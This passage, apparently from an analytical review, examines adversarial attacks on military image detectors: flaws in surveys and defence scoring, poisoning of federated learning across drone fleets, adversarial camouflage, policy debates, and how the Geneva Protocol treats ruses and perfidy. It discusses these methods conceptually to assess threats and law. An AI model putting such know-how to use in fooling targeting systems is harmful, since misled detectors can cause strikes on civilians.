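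Choosing the highest reported success rate makes an attack look stronger than it is, even when every team reports its results honestly. Suppose ten teams each try a patch 20 times, and its true success rate is 30 percent. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one team will see it work nine or more times, and a table of the highest rates would then show 45 percent or more.

In their survey, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also dismiss the sceptics rather quickly. A 2017 study by Lu and colleagues found that altered stop signs could fool a network at some distances and angles but did not reliably fool object detectors. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reply that the experiment was simple and that attacks have improved since. As their main counterexample, they cite a 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, which they say deceived object detection with stickers on stop signs. Li's table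 lists the same experiment as an attack on a classifier. Lu's team was arguing about exactly this difference between classifiers and detectors, since a detector also has to find the sign in the scene as the car approaches.

To compare defences, the Lancaster team gives each one a mark between 0 and 1 for speed (R), adaptability to new attacks (A), how well a person can understand its output (I), and efficiency (E). The score is

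5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4

No term in the score measures how many known attacks the defence stops or how much it reduces accuracy. A fast, efficient and easily understood defence that failed against every new attack would score 3.75. Some marks are also hard to reconcile with the survey's text, which rates certified defences as poor at adapting because their proofs cover only limited attacks. PatchCleanser, a certified defence against small patches, still gets full marks for adaptability.

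One of the 30 methods is the lead author's own. It belongs to a category of combined defences that the survey introduces and recommends as the best fit for autonomous systems. The marking scheme also gives full marks for understandable output to methods whose output is explained by comparison with stored examples, including this one. Still, the method scored only 3.5, and half of the 30 scored higher.

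The same survey describes a military threat that has received less attention than patches. A fleet of reconnaissance drones looks for armed vehicles and improves its detector through federated learning, in which each drone retrains its own copy and shares only the changes to the model. An enemy who controls one drone could send harmful changes to the rest. Privacy measures that hide each drone's contribution would make the compromised drone harder to find. An army that owns all the drones needs this privacy less, so it could inspect every update before merging it.

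### A cheap weapon, an old trick or a testing problem

Policy writers often present adversarial attacks as a cheap weapon for the weaker side. The Belfer Center describes a hypothetical terrorist who needs only a good pair of shoes and $1.50 worth of tape to make self-driving cars misread stop signs. By taping signs at the largest junctions, the terrorist could bring a city's transport to a halt. The $1.50 leaves out the work of finding a pattern that fools the right model, which for a military target may require a captured drone. As far as anyone knows, nobody did this work for the paint that Russian crews put on their trucks, which is why it was cheap.

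The same report compares attacks on image classifiers to the inflatable tanks of 1944, because German analysts also had only shapes and markings to go on. It treats the attacks as an old form of deception with a new target. The comparison is useful for commanders, who already know that a decoy has to suit the enemy's way of looking. It is less helpful for engineers, because a detector has to be retrained, whereas an analyst who learned about the decoys could start looking for tracks in the mud.

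Other authors treat the problem as one of testing and procurement. The Belfer Center proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for card payments. Companies would have to assess the risk of attack and prepare a response before they could sell AI to the government. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, warns that if a ministry's contract specifies only accuracy, a supplier may deliver a model that is accurate but easy to fool, because hardening a model can lower its score on ordinary images. A compliance programme would catch this only if it included an attack test, which a checklist of good practices need not include.

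Alhajjar, writing for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, considers the threat "underestimated" in the military industry. His examples of successful attacks are civilian, including a school bus that a classifier labelled an ostrich and tape that could send a car through a stop sign. His military examples, such as a fighter jet mistaken for a bird, are hypothetical. He recommends keeping people involved because they can recognise an attack and correct the machine. Shaza Arif, in a December 2025 article for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, agrees that this is one of the main remedies, but notes that armies buy AI to decide faster and that having a person check its output slows decisions down. She adds that people may be too little involved in surveillance to help.

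Arif worries more about escalation. Deterrence depends on each side's judgement of what the other can and intends to do, and corrupted radar or surveillance data could lead a government to act on a threat that does not exist. She suggests that hostile states warn each other about anomalous behaviour. A state might be reluctant to do this in a crisis, because it would be admitting that its sensors had failed. The article gives her own views and cites one of her earlier articles and two blog posts, but no experiments.

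The main dissent from this literature comes from RAND, which found that many attacks to hide objects would be infeasible. Most of the policy studies examine only whether an attacker can fool a model, not whether doing so would help an army complete a task.

### Should an army attack the enemy's models?

Strom argues that soldiers should deceive enemy machines to gain time to move. Infantry normally advance while other soldiers fire at the enemy to make them take cover. A machine feels no fear, so gunfire stops it only by damaging it, and soldiers will need another way to gain that time. Strom's case for the need is stronger than his case for deception, because smoke and jamming can also stop a machine from seeing or communicating.

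His experiment compared evasion with poisoning on simulated data, using a linear classifier to separate two groups of points on a plane. In 10,000 trials, the change needed to poison one training point was on average 165 times as large as the change needed to push a target point across the boundary. Poisoning needed a larger change because the altered point had to shift the whole boundary past the target, against the influence of all the other training points. But poisoning did more general damage, leaving the classifier 77.5 percent as accurate as before.

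These results do not carry over to cameras, because small changes can add up across the thousands of pixels in an image, while Strom's data had only two dimensions. Strom also assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and its data, and he found that an attacker with only approximate knowledge was at a considerable disadvantage. He concedes that the smallest possible attacks would be hard to use in the field. Soldiers who cover a tank in branches are not trying to make a small change, and he proposes building adversarial patterns into camouflage and testing whether ordinary camouflage already works on detectors.

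CSET is more doubtful about attacking, even though its primer says that defenders "appear to be losing". It accepts that the United States could use such attacks to good effect, and that the threat of them might discourage other countries from fielding dangerous AI weapons. But it concludes that the benefits often do not outweigh the drawbacks. American attacks could alienate the researchers who develop the technology, and the United States could instead set an example of restraint. The effect of restraint is uncertain because the methods are public and attack code is already widespread. The Belfer Center mentions that such attacks could also protect people from surveillance by their own government, a use that neither military argument considers.

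The evidence for Chinese interest is indirect. Defense One describes saturation attacks, but these are closer to flooding a system than to calculating a pattern. Most of the designers of the CDUPatch camouflage work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Together, these show that Chinese military researchers work on the same problem, but not that Chinese commanders plan to use the results.

### When a pattern turns a bus into a target

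The rules most relevant to such deception are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction and precaution as binding. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

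Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available and what the commander knows. A commander who knows that a painted pattern can make a detector label a civilian bus as a launcher has reason to want a second sensor or a human check before a strike. Even if the enemy painted the bus, the commander must still take these precautions, because the Protocol does not release one side from its duties to civilians when the other breaks the rules.

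The Protocol permits the deceiving army to use ruses of war and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. A pattern that makes a detector overlook a launcher would normally count as camouflage, and a dummy launcher in an empty field is a decoy. But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule. An army that deliberately made its enemy's drone strike a school bus would be using the enemy's weapon to attack civilians, and could hardly defend this as a ruse.

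A launcher that an enemy detector labels as a civilian lorry is a harder case. The Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that trust. It gives pretending to be a civilian as an example. A crew that uses the false label only to avoid being hit does not kill, injure or capture anyone by using it, so this is probably not perfidy. If the crew uses the label to get within range and then fires, the answer may depend on whether anyone can invite the trust of a machine. A person looking at the vehicle would see a launcher with a strange pattern, but a reviewer who sees only the words "civilian lorry" would be deceived, and the crew may have counted on that. The treaty's wording assumes a human adversary and does not settle the question.

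The new UN text on autonomous weapons offers little help. An expert group in Geneva adopted the non-binding report on 5 September 2026 after three years of work. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In principle, that restriction could cover a weapon so easily fooled that it cannot distinguish a bus from a launcher.

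Human Rights Watch does not list enemy manipulation among the subjects that the text covers or that states removed. But the final version dropped references to reliability and predictability, where a duty to test weapons against deception would fit most naturally, and to design and development, the stages at which such testing is cheapest. The changes came late. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, and TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgement and control. According to a UN transcript, Turkey then stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control.

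Scope is another limit. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If the final version keeps that description, it will not cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets to people, even though a misled detector could cause the wrong strike there too. A binding treaty is at best years away. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

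### Results that reviewers do not see

Most of the evidence comes from civilian stand-ins. The Lancaster survey finds that researchers test many well-known defences almost exclusively on collections of everyday photographs, and that good results on these often overstate how safe the defences are in real use. The same practice may also overstate how well attacks work, because attacks probably transfer more easily within one uniform dataset, as in RAND's test, than between two armies' separate sets of photographs.

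Failed attacks are probably missing too, as RAND's trouble replicating some published ones suggests. Lopez Pellicer's screening would make this gap hard to spot because it required papers to appear in a well-ranked journal or conference or be a "high-impact" preprint. A report that a patch did not work is less likely to qualify. The survey relaxed its rules for physical attacks and real-world studies, but it could still include only failures that had been written up.

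Secrecy, by contrast, could make the published literature understate the threat. An army that finds a working attack on an enemy detector will want to keep it secret so that it stays usable, and one that finds a weakness in its own detector will want to hide it. Outsiders can't tell how many such results exist, so secrecy is a reason for wider uncertainty about the threat, not for assuming the worst.

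The researchers' sponsors and employers also have interests. Grants from the US National Security Agency and the Army Research Laboratory supported Alhajjar's research, and a British programme on the security of autonomous systems paid for part of the Lancaster survey. Strom, a serving officer, asks his department to spend more on deceiving AI. None of this shows that money changed a result, and RAND reached its sceptical conclusion while working for the Pentagon. Influence on the choice of questions is easier to document. For example, RAND left out decoys and SABER excluded defence.
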